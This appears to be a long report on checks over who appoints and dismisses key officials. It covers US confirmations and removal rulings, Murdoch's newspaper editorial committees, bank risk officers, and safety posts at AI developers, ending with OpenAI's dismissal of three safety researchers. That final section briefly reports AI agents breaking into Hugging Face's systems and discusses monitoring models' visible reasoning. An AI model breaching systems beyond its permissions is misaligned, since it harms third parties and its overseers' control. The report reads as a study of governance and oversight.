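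Other research compares political appointees with career managers, who rise through the civil service. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) used scores that the George W. Bush administration gave to federal programmes. Programmes run by politically appointed bureau chiefs scored systematically lower than those run by career managers, who had more experience of their bureaus and stayed longer. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2010) studied 1,016 programmes and found that those run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than the rest, including those run by other political appointees.

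Presidents don't assign managers to programmes at random, so part of the gap between appointees and career officials could reflect the programmes they ran. A government's scores for its own programmes may also be politically biased, though Gallo and Lewis tried to correct for this. If the gap is real, any vetting of these appointees, including Senate confirmation where it was required, did not ensure that they managed as well as career officials.

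Agencies do worse under acting heads, who are often career officials, yet programmes do better under career managers. The likely explanation is that career officials' experience helps, but holding a post only temporarily makes them less effective. Richardson and colleagues suggest that agencies with persistent vacancies might perform better if their top posts became permanent career posts. The Senate would lose its vote on those posts, but the agencies would gain leaders with experience and more time in office.

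### A senator's price for a vote

A veto holder may want something unrelated to the nominee. In January 2026, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating him. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, saw the investigation as a threat to the central bank's independence from politics. Reuters reported that he vowed to block any nominee to the Federal Reserve while the investigation remained open. His vow covered Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice to succeed Powell when Powell's term as chair ended on 15 May.

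One senator out of a hundred could do this because the nomination had to go through the Senate Banking Committee. Republicans had a 13 to 11 majority there, so the vote could fail if one of them defected (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If Tillis had voted with all the Democrats, the committee would have split 12 to 12.

The Justice Department dropped the investigation on Friday 24 April. Two days later, Tillis said he was ready to support Warsh, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Thom Tillis says he’s ready to move ahead with confirming Warsh* (2026). His decision removed the last major obstacle to confirmation.

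Tillis had no objection to Warsh, and even predicted that he would be a great chair. He used his vote to seek a concession on another matter, a kind of bargain that the earlier model leaves out. The timing suggests that this worked, although the many people in Congress who already regarded the investigation as an abuse of power may also have influenced the Justice Department. The department's concession was easier to reverse than Tillis's, because the Senate cannot take back a confirmation vote once the nominee is in office. The Week's *Tillis drops Fed nominee block after DOJ ends probe* quotes the prosecutor, Jeanine Pirro, as saying that she would "not hesitate to restart" the investigation if the facts justified it.

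Democrats had a different complaint, that Warsh would do what Trump wanted on interest rates, and Tillis's stand did not address it. In their view, the president still got the nominee he wanted even though Tillis had used his veto successfully.

A committee at an AI developer could bargain in the same way. If it must approve a new head of safety, it might refuse until the chief executive agrees to delay a release. This would give the committee some of the influence of a formal release veto, but only until the post was filled. The amount of influence would depend on how badly the chief executive wanted to fill it.

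### Protection from dismissal after June 2026

For most of the last century, Congress could protect members of many independent agencies from dismissal. For example, the statute that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, and courts at first applied the precedent broadly to agencies run by multi-member boards.

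President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, despite the restriction on removing commissioners. According to the National Constitution Center, she sued, and a federal district court ruled in her favour because of the 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that presidents may now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and that the Federal Reserve is the one important exception.

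On the same day, the Court allowed Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, to keep her post for the time being. The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". Trump had tried to dismiss Cook in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Court held by five votes to four that he had not given her enough notice or an opportunity to respond, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

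Cook's victory is not final. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook* (2026) explains that the ruling keeps a lower court's order in force until the lawsuit over her removal ends. The Court ruled on the procedure, so the allegations against her may still matter. A right to notice and a hearing gives an office-holder time and forces the person dismissing them to state a case, but it may not save the job if the case is good enough.

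Without protection from dismissal, a president could remove a hostile majority of the Federal Reserve's board in a day. The board has seven seats with 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years on average. A president who has to wait for terms to expire would fill about two seats in four years, though resignations may open up others.

The president still needs the Senate's consent to fill an empty seat on the FTC and cannot appoint an acting commissioner, but can now change the commission's decisions without filling a seat, by dismissing members. If a commission's members were at 10, 25, 40, 60 and 80, like the safety committee in the earlier example, dismissing the members at 10 and 25 would make the member at 60 decisive instead of the one at 40. The Senate has no vote on that change, and the president can keep it by not nominating anyone, provided that three members are enough to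 do business.

The law allowed Slaughter and Cook to be dismissed only for certain reasons. The same president tried to remove both, and the same court ruled on both cases on the same day, but Slaughter lost her post while Cook has kept hers so far. Their protection therefore depended on what a court was willing to enforce as well as on the statute. The Slaughter ruling concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it does not stop a company from protecting its officers through its charter or contracts. But that protection would need someone with both the right and the will to enforce it.

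### Screening or delay?

Critics of confirmation can point to most of the evidence above. The process is slow, hundreds of posts have no confirmed holder for long periods, and agencies with long vacancies get lower ratings. Votes can divide along party lines even for administrative jobs, as when the Senate confirmed Kiran Ahuja as head of the Office of Personnel Management in June 2021. That was five months after Biden took office, which Richardson and colleagues call relatively quick. A senator may also hold up a nominee for reasons unrelated to the job, as Tillis did. And if the Senate's approval mainly reflects which party controls it, confirmation is weak evidence of a nominee's competence or honesty.

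Supporters of confirmation votes reply that much of the screening happens before a vote, when presidents drop candidates who would have trouble in the Senate. On this view, presidents' efforts to avoid confirmation are a sign that it constrains them. Trump said in a 2019 interview that he liked having acting officials because "I can move so quickly, gives me more flexibility".

Both sides could cite that remark. Flexibility may mean being able to choose people whom the Senate would refuse, which suggests that confirmation screens candidates, but speed may just mean avoiding the wait for a vote. Kinane's data are ambiguous in the same way. A president could use acting officials because the Senate would reject the preferred candidates or because it would take months to approve them.

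To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar posts with and without a vote, or find out whom presidents considered and dropped. The studies of vacancies and performance do neither. They measure the harm from having no confirmed leader fairly directly, but they cannot measure the harm that unsuitable leaders would have done if nobody had been able to reject them. This kind of research will therefore tend to make confirmation votes look worse than they are. The benefits may still be modest even for the most prominent posts, as Cameron and Kastellec's results for the Supreme Court suggest.

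Confirmation delays would probably be a smaller problem at an AI developer. The Senate has to consider candidates for more than a thousand posts, while a company's committee might review only a chief executive and one or two heads of safety, and could meet within days. Acting appointments could cause as much trouble at a company as in government. A 90-day limit on acting heads of safety would achieve little if the chief executive could then give the same person the same duties under another title, much as agencies can delegate a vacant post's functions after the time limit expires.

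## What happened when private firms gave outsiders a say over appointments?

The buyer of a company sometimes accepts an appointment check as a condition of the purchase. Some of the best-documented cases involve newspapers, because politicians, journalists and sellers often fear that a new owner will tell the editor what to print. Like a head of safety at an AI developer, an editor may have to make decisions that cost the owner money.

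In 1981, Rupert Murdoch agreed that a group of independent directors would have to approve the appointment or dismissal of the editors of The Times and The Sunday Times in London. In 2007, he agreed to a similar committee for The Wall Street Journal in New York.

### The rule at The Times

In October 1980, the Thomson company announced that it would close The Times and The Sunday Times the following March unless it found a buyer. It blamed its losses on years of disputes with the printing unions, according to *Media Policy*, a chapter in the report of the Leveson public inquiry into the British press. Murdoch's company, News International (now News UK), already owned two popular papers, The Sun and the News of the World. Because their circulation was so large, the company needed written consent from the trade secretary, John Biffen, to buy more. Biffen would normally have had to wait for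 a report from the competition regulator, but the law made an exception for urgent cases involving papers that were not economic to run. He gave his consent on 27 January 1981 without a report, subject to eight conditions.

The conditions barred the company from appointing or dismissing either editor without the approval of most of the "independent national directors", who sat on the board of the papers' holding company. The rules on editorial independence went into the articles of association, the British equivalent of a charter and bylaws, and the company could not change them without the minister's consent. Anyone who knowingly took part in breaking a condition could be imprisoned for up to two years.

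The directors also had a strong say in who joined them. Bagnall, Eccles and colleagues, the six directors in 2011, told the Leveson Inquiry that year in their *Witness Statement* that the remaining directors nominated someone whenever a seat fell vacant. The holding company's chairman could reject the nominee. But if the two sides had not agreed on anyone after four months, the directors' nominee joined automatically, so the chairman could not keep a seat empty by refusing everyone. In practice, the two sides discussed a list of candidates, and each rejected some of the other's.

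### Resignation under pressure

The first test came about a year later. Harold Evans had edited The Sunday Times since 1967 and moved to The Times after the purchase. He knew the rules well because he had sat on the committee that questioned Murdoch about his promises before the sale.

In the Leveson Inquiry's *Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012* (2012), Evans said under oath that he and Murdoch got on well for six months, then fell out in the autumn of 1981, mainly because the paper would not always support the government's economic policy. He said that Murdoch summoned Evans's staff without telling him, and that the company never gave him the budget it had promised and told him he could not send a reporter to a fire without written authorisation.

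The independent directors were willing to stand up to Murdoch. When a board meeting attended by only two of nine directors transferred ownership of the papers' titles to News International, they forced him to reverse the transfer. Evans testified that Murdoch asked them to approve Evans's resignation, and that they told Murdoch he would have to ask Evans. Four of them supported Evans, one less strongly than the rest. A fifth, whom Evans called Murdoch's appointee, made clear that he would not help Evans, and the sixth seat was vacant. With four directors against him, Murdoch could not have dismissed Evans under the rules.

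Evans resigned anyway, on 15 March 1982. He told the inquiry that he had been tempted to stay and fight, but was demoralised and did not want to keep producing a newspaper in those conditions.

Murdoch, however, testified that he removed Evans because he had heard that the staff were close to an insurrection (Ponsford 2012, *Sir Harold Evans*). A history of the paper, quoted in *Cross Words*, Ascherson's review of books about The Times, gives this some support. The deputy editor, Charles Douglas-Home, and the managing editor had both offered to resign. Murdoch refused to let them go, asked for Evans's resignation instead and chose Douglas-Home as the next editor.

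If Evans had lost his staff's confidence, Murdoch had a respectable reason to replace him. The rule required Murdoch to persuade the independent directors of this before dismissing Evans, but Evans resigned, so Murdoch never had to. The directors still had to approve Douglas-Home as Evans's successor, but rejecting him would not have brought Evans back.

Two weeks later, an opposition member of Parliament called this constructive dismissal, which means treating an employee so badly that they have little choice but to leave. Hansard's *HC Deb 29 March 1982 vol 21 cc3-4* (1982), the official record, reports Biffen's answer that nobody had broken the conditions and that Evans could have taken his case to the independent directors but chose not to. Evans later disputed this, saying that he had asked several of them for help. But Biffen was right about the wording of the conditions, which covered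 dismissals and not resignations. The threat of prison did not protect Evans, because Murdoch could get him to resign without committing the offence.

The Wall Street Journal's committee had even less influence over a departure. The Bancroft family, which had controlled the paper's parent company, Dow Jones, for a century, made the committee a condition of selling to Murdoch's News Corporation. The committee had the right to approve the hiring and firing of the top editors, but Murdoch would not let the family control it, according to Fortune's *Inside the Wall Street Journal's editorial shuffle* (2008). He said he could not spend $5 billion of his shareholders' money "and not be able to run the business".

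News Corporation completed the purchase in December 2007. On 22 April 2008, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned after less than a year in the job. The Journal reported that he "had been pressured to resign" before the committee knew about it, according to Adweek's *Dow Jones Committee Condemns News Corp. Handling of Brauchli Resignation*. The committee complained that learning of this afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit" of its agreement with the company, according to Talking Biz News, a business journalism website. Brauchli became an adviser to News Corporation.

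The committee said it would be more active in the search for Brauchli's successor, according to Newswatch's *WSJ editors resignation process flawed* (2008). It then approved Robert Thomson, the paper's publisher, although it had criticised his part in Brauchli's departure. When an interviewer asked whether the committee had simply signed off on something already decided, its chair, Thomas Bray, replied, "That did trouble us," but said it had to weigh this against Thomson's long record as a distinguished editor (Poynter, 2011). Some senators have had a similar reason for confirming Supreme Court nominees whose views they dislike. This is a reasonable way to judge a candidate, but it also meant that Murdoch's company faced no consequences for bypassing the committee.

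Dean Starkman of the Columbia Journalism Review argued that the committee should have acted even though Brauchli did not object to leaving, because its duties were to the newspaper and its readers, not to Brauchli (Talking Biz News, *WSJ editorial oversight committee failed in first test*, 2008). This is a good objection to any rule that works only if the person under pressure resists. An editor may prefer a quiet exit to a long fight, especially if the owner offers another job, but readers lose the same protection whether or not the editor objects.

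A committee can't make someone stay in a job, but a company could require the committee to interview anyone leaving a protected post and to treat a resignation the owner asked for as a dismissal. The committee could then refuse to consider a successor until it knew why the last person had left. Such a rule might have helped at the Journal, where the committee did not know what was happening, but it would have helped Evans less because his directors already knew.

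### The acting editors of 2013

The independent directors of The Times eventually refused to approve an appointment. In December 2012, James Harding left as editor after learning that Murdoch wanted someone else. The company proposed to replace him with John Witherow, the editor of The Sunday Times, and to promote Witherow's deputy, Martin Ivens, to run that paper. The directors declined to approve either man as a permanent editor.

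The company put both men in the jobs anyway, as acting editors. Daily Maverick (2013) quotes the company's chief executive, Mike Darcey, as saying that the papers needed "strong and stable leadership" while talks with the directors continued. The rule required the directors' consent to appoint an editor but did not mention acting editors. News UK's *Undertakings instead of conditions attached to the Secretary of State's consent*, a later version of the conditions, has largely the same wording. It also has no time limit on a temporary appointment and no rule about who chooses the temporary editor.

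The directors were apparently less worried about Witherow and Ivens than about a merger of the two papers, which the 1981 conditions did not allow. The stand-off lasted nine months, according to the news trade magazine Press Gazette. The directors then interviewed both men a second time and approved them.

In return, the company gave the directors written assurances that it would keep the papers separate. The directors said in a statement, reproduced in InPublishing's *Times and Sunday Times Editors confirmed*, that they would commission independent audits of any plan that might affect the papers' separate characters. Staff would also be able to report concerns to the directors through the company's whistleblowing service.

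The veto did not change who ran the papers, because the owner's candidates ran them from January. This is a real case of the earlier worked example, in which a committee loses its influence over an appointment when the chief executive's favourite takes over after a refusal. The directors did get something in return for their consent, as Senator Tillis did when he held up the nomination to the Federal Reserve, but the main assurance they received was a promise to obey a condition that had bound the company since 1981.

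The company negotiated for nine months even though its candidates already had the jobs, likely in part because it wanted something else from the directors. News UK's *Statement on appointment of The Times editor*, issued in January 2013, says the company was losing too much money to leave the 1981 conditions as they were. It expected the directors to recommend to the government how the papers could restructure to cut costs. The directors could help or hinder that plan, which gave them more bargaining power than their veto over the editors did.

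### How the veto ended

The company got most of that restructuring six years later. In January 2019, it asked the government to let the two papers share journalists and other resources, and the government agreed in July. The new terms kept the veto over editors and in some ways strengthened the directors' position. The directors had to report to the government on whether the company was keeping its promises, and each could serve for at most nine years, which made them less likely to grow too close to the owner.

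In February 2021, the company asked the government to end the conditions altogether. It argued that readers were leaving printed newspapers and that none of its competitors had to follow such rules. The government consulted the competition regulator and Ofcom, the media regulator, and summarized their advice in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Consultation on minded to decision by the Secretary of State*. The competition regulator found that keeping the papers separate was costly, but that the independent directors accounted for only a small part of the papers' costs. The financial argument therefore mainly supported letting the papers merge their operations, which the government could have allowed while keeping the veto.

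Ofcom said ending the conditions would give the owner more opportunity to influence the papers. On balance, it thought this was unlikely to harm the public interest, because readers had many other news sources and the papers had commercial reasons to stay accurate. The second reason is weaker. The 1981 conditions existed because people doubted that commercial interest alone would restrain an owner.

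The independent directors did not defend their own veto. Likierman wrote to the government on their behalf that the conditions were "no longer relevant" because technology had changed the industry so much (*Letters from Editors and INDs*). They thought the editors' contracts were the best way to protect editorial independence. Both editors also supported the company's request. The government received no objections to its final proposal, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022), and released the company from the conditions on 10 February 2022.

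A month later, 17 directors of the holding company resigned, leaving only its chief executive and chief financial officer on the board. Tobitt (2022) reports in *Director purge at Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch's legal undertakings end* that the company had proposed a committee of at least three people to monitor editorial independence and mediate disputes. The law no longer requires the company to have such a committee.

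A contract is a weak substitute for the old rule. It gives the editor the right to object, but the editor may be too tired or too well paid to use it, as Evans's and Brauchli's departures suggest. The editor and the company can also agree to change the contract without asking anyone else. And it gives nobody a veto over the choice of the next editor.

Ganghof and Eppner's research on governments suggested that vetoes last longer when the people who hold them agree with the people they restrain. At The Times, such agreement helped to end the veto. The company couldn't remove it alone, but it could once the directors, the editors and the minister had all stopped objecting. The directors may have been right that the industry had changed. Decades of choosing new directors in consultation with the company's chairman may also have produced a group that saw things much as the company did.

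### Who had a reason to enforce it

People who insist on an appointment check often have most of their power before the deal closes. The Bancrofts could refuse to sell Dow Jones, but once they had sold it they could not threaten to take it back. Biffen could refuse to let Murdoch buy The Times, and after the sale the company still needed a minister's consent to change the conditions. This is probably one reason the conditions lasted 41 years.

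But Biffen also had reasons not to find a breach. He had let Murdoch buy the papers on these conditions without an investigation by the competition regulator, so finding that Murdoch had broken them within 14 months would have embarrassed him too. Evans claimed that the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had helped Murdoch to buy the papers in return for political support. The Leveson Inquiry found no record of an explicit deal, but it criticised the secrecy of a lunch in January 1981 at which Murdoch told Thatcher about his bid. The lunch did not become public for over 30 years.

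A committee's right to information helps only if the committee uses it. The Dow Jones committee's charter gave it access to all of the company's books, records and staff. In 2011, during the phone-hacking scandal at Murdoch's British papers, two US senators wrote to ask the committee what it was doing. They were surprised that it seemed to have ruled out any further investigation at Dow Jones, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Boxer, Rockefeller Call for Answers from Dow Jones Editorial Oversight Committee*. In 2008, too, the committee had the right to ask about Brauchli but did not know it had any reason to.

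News Corporation offered the same kind of check again when it tried to buy the rest of the broadcaster BSkyB. It proposed an independent board that would approve the hiring and firing of the editor of Sky News, but withdrew its bid in July 2011. The offer may have been sincere, but a buyer who has seen how such boards work might also regard one as a small concession to make in return for approval of a purchase.

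### The cases nobody writes about

These stories probably make outside vetoes look weaker than they are, because a famous editor's resignation is covered in newspapers and a public inquiry, while an owner's decision not to propose an unsuitable editor leaves no record. Bagnall and colleagues thought their role worked mainly by deterring interference, and compared it to a nuclear weapon. They pointed out that the editors of The Times and The Sunday Times had been free to report on the phone hacking scandal at the News of the World, which had the same owner. But the directors were judging their own usefulness, and the editors might have covered the scandal just as freely without them.

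The directors also recognised the limits of their power. They wrote that an owner with strong views was unlikely to propose an editor with very different ones, and that an owner could remove an editor "by means other than dismissal". Editors had the right to appeal to the directors against interference, but by 2011 none had formally done so. That could mean the owner rarely interfered or that the editors did not think an appeal would help.

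Other checks have attracted much less attention. Bagnall and colleagues mention that The Guardian and The Economist have long had similar arrangements, but describe no disputes over them. InPublishing reported that when The Economist made Zanny Minton Beddoes its editor, its chairman said the board had chosen her. Such an announcement doesn't show whether anyone else had to agree, or whether the board had dropped another candidate because it expected an objection. A check may therefore work for decades and leave researchers almost no evidence to study.

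The disputes at The Times and the Wall Street Journal all involved one owner, who took an unusually close interest in his newspapers. They are good evidence of how a determined owner can get round a veto, but we can learn little from them about how often owners try.

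## Can the head of a safety function be protected from the chief executive?

A bank's chief risk officer leads the staff who estimate how much the bank could lose, and sometimes has to tell colleagues to give up profitable business. The head of safety at an AI developer is in a similar position when recommending a delay to a release. Both have a reason to keep quiet if the chief executive can dismiss them at will. Bank regulators have tried to address this by giving the board a say in who serves as chief risk officer.

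### Chief risk officers

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidelines in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The guidelines require the board or its risk committee to approve the chief risk executive's appointment, removal and pay. The chief risk executive has unrestricted access to the board, and no executive who runs a profit-making part of the bank may oversee the risk staff.

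The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, makes similar recommendations in its *Corporate governance principles for banks*, published in 2015. The board or its risk committee should approve any change to the chief risk officer's post, including a dismissal. If the officer is removed, the bank should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator. Under these recommendations, a bank can still replace a poor risk officer, but the chief executive can't do it alone or in secret.

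Large listed US bank holding companies that had stronger risk functions before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), which covers 1995 to 2010. They scored each bank on matters such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

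A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad loans, so what the score measures may not have caused all of the difference. The score also measures the officer's status and the board's attention, not protection from dismissal. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) came closer to measuring that protection. They found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better returns during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive.

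Later research is less encouraging. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that large US banks used more of the new, risky derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. They suggest that other managers became less careful once someone else was responsible for risk, and that many risk officers saw their job as increasing returns. An AI developer could have the same problem if its engineers came to see safety as the safety team's job.

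### Paul Moore and HBOS

HBOS was a large British bank that nearly collapsed in 2008 and had to be taken over by a rival, Lloyds TSB. Paul Moore was its head of regulatory risk until late 2004. In February 2009, he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He said that the chief executive, James Crosby, then dismissed him.

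Moore's successor had never run a risk function and had spent her career in sales, the part of the bank he had been warning about. Her appointment may have mattered more than his dismissal, because a bank that replaces a difficult risk officer with an equally independent one loses little.

HBOS and Crosby rejected Moore's account. The bank had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate his claims, and KPMG found no merit in them. Critics pointed out that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator the day after Moore's evidence became public, and denied wrongdoing. The bank's near-collapse doesn't prove why Crosby dismissed Moore four years earlier. A rule like the Basel Committee's would have required HBOS's board to approve both the dismissal and the successor, but the board had heard Moore's warnings and might well have approved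 both anyway.

### The Facebook order and data protection officers

In 2019, Facebook, now called Meta, settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) by paying a $5 billion penalty and accepting a new order on how it would handle users' data. The order required it to appoint compliance officers to run its privacy programme. An independent board committee had to approve these officers, and only that committee could remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could not dismiss them even though he controlled most of the shareholders' votes.

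In May 2023, the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order. It said an independent assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. It also alleged that Meta had misled parents about a messaging app for children and misrepresented how much data outside developers could obtain. Meta called the move a political stunt. Some of the alleged conduct predated the order, and none of the allegations concerned the removal of a compliance officer. The officers may have kept their independence but lacked the influence to fix the programme.

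The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protects a similar officer in another way. It requires many organisations to have a data protection officer, who monitors whether they obey data protection law and reports to the highest level of management. The employer cannot dismiss or penalise the officer for doing that job. However, management can choose the officer without outside approval, and the regulation does not prevent dismissal for other reasons.

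An employer can always give another motive, such as a reorganisation. The German company Leistritz gave this reason when it dismissed its data protection officer and moved the work to an outside provider. German law requires a serious reason for any such dismissal. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Germany could keep this rule, which is stricter than the EU's, provided it did not undermine the EU regulation's aims. A check on every dismissal is easier to enforce than a ban on dismissals for a bad reason, because nobody has to prove the employer's motive.

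### Who appoints safety officers at AI developers?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, describes the Safety Advisory Group as an internal group of company leaders. The group reviews whether safeguards are good enough and may recommend approving a release, testing the model further or strengthening the protections. Its advice then goes to OpenAI's leadership for a final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

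The group therefore has no release veto. Its members are also employees, so the chief executive has power over their jobs unless a rule removes it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation kept powers over the choice of the company's directors and over safety decisions, including releases. The campaign group mentions no right to approve or dismiss safety officers.

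The advisory group's role may also be shrinking. Not For Private Gain notes that a narrower policy, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and EU law, does not make the group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which would allow OpenAI to skip the review.

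Individual safety posts have changed hands often. In July 2024, OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry as head of preparedness, the post responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, and reassigned him to work on AI reasoning, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Executives Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over his duties. Weng later left the company and Candela moved to lead recruiting, so the post had no dedicated permanent head when OpenAI advertised it in December 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

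The next head was Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic. By August 2026 he had moved to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves, according to ETV Bharat's Hindi-language article *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had disbanded the whole preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and told ETV Bharat that the leaders working on each kind of risk now reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that OpenAI reorganised the work, but they disagree about whether a team still existed afterwards.

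Jain had become interim head of safety systems a month earlier, while the company looked for a permanent one. She replaced Johannes Heidecke, who had held the job since 2024 and left in July during a reorganisation that put safety and research under one executive, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. In August, OpenAI's spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" without the word "interim".

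If a committee had to confirm the head of safety, the difference between an interim and a permanent head would matter, as it does for US agencies. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone outside OpenAI's management had to approve either kind of appointment. A rule against dismissal would not be enough, because Madry and Scandinaro both moved to other jobs at OpenAI. A check would also have to cover reassignment, as the Basel Committee's does.

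Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Under the October 2024 version of that policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to release, and the officer had to tell the board about serious breaches. But the policy did not specify who appoints the officer or may dismiss them. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders and its chief science officer, took over the post that month from another founder, Sam McCandlish. A founder may find it easier than an ordinary employee to disagree with the chief executive, but as chief science officer Kaplan also has a stake in the models he is judging.

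When Stelling and colleagues compared developers' safety policies, they gave Anthropic 75% for describing a dedicated risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each got 25% for mentioning a related role. The other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, scored zero. Google DeepMind and Meta employ people to do this work, but outsiders could find no rule in their policies about who chooses or dismisses them. Meta's privacy officers, whose roles the FTC's order created, have a protection on paper that the company's AI risk policy did not give anyone.

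### The three dismissals at OpenAI

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, none of whom headed the safety function. Korbak and Balesni were researchers who had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

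All three had also argued for keeping AI models' reasoning visible. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Some new designs could make models more capable while revealing less of their reasoning. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model used such a design. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story.

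The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what followed. OpenAI's security staff called in the three and some other employees and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an outside safety group, of being the leaker. They found that some of the three had talked to him on the messaging app Signal with disappearing messages turned on. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

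Each says that OpenAI gave a different reason. Korbak says the company told him, only orally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He was working on an agreement between developers not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Balesni discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

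Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she had done wrong. The letter also says that none of the three was the source of the story in The Information. Greenblatt denies it too.

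OpenAI responded the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It would not give details, because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

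Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three after an investigation into the handling of information. They also agree that Korbak's job included talking to METR, and that he and Balesni used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, who was working for METR on the investigation. OpenAI also says it agrees with the letter that developers should keep their models' reasoning visible and let outside assessors in. The two sides disagree about whether the three mishandled confidential information and whether that was OpenAI's real reason for dismissing them.

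Some evidence favours OpenAI. The letter itself says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition asking for slower AI development, and the company plainly did not dismiss them all. It also questioned other employees about the leak, so the three were not the only suspects. But OpenAI has published no example of what they shared or with whom, and the reasons the three say they were given are vague for a step as serious as dismissal.

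Silence may simply be safer for an employer. OpenAI dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024, also over an alleged leak. He says he lost his job for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse. If so, OpenAI would have a reason to say little this time, whether or not its case was good.

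The three had already lost their jobs when they addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to two advisory bodies, one of them the Safety Advisory Group. If one of these bodies had needed to approve the dismissals, OpenAI would have had to show it the evidence first, and could have done so without making anything public. The committee could then have told staff whether the case for the dismissals was sound. Instead, Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders.

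Protecting the head of safety would not have helped them. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. The rules for banks and Facebook protect only the top officers, who remain free to dismiss their own staff. A developer could extend the check to anyone who investigates an incident or works with outside assessors, but this would cover far more people, and the committee might end up hearing ordinary performance disputes.

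On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but it does not oblige the company to answer or to reinstate anyone.

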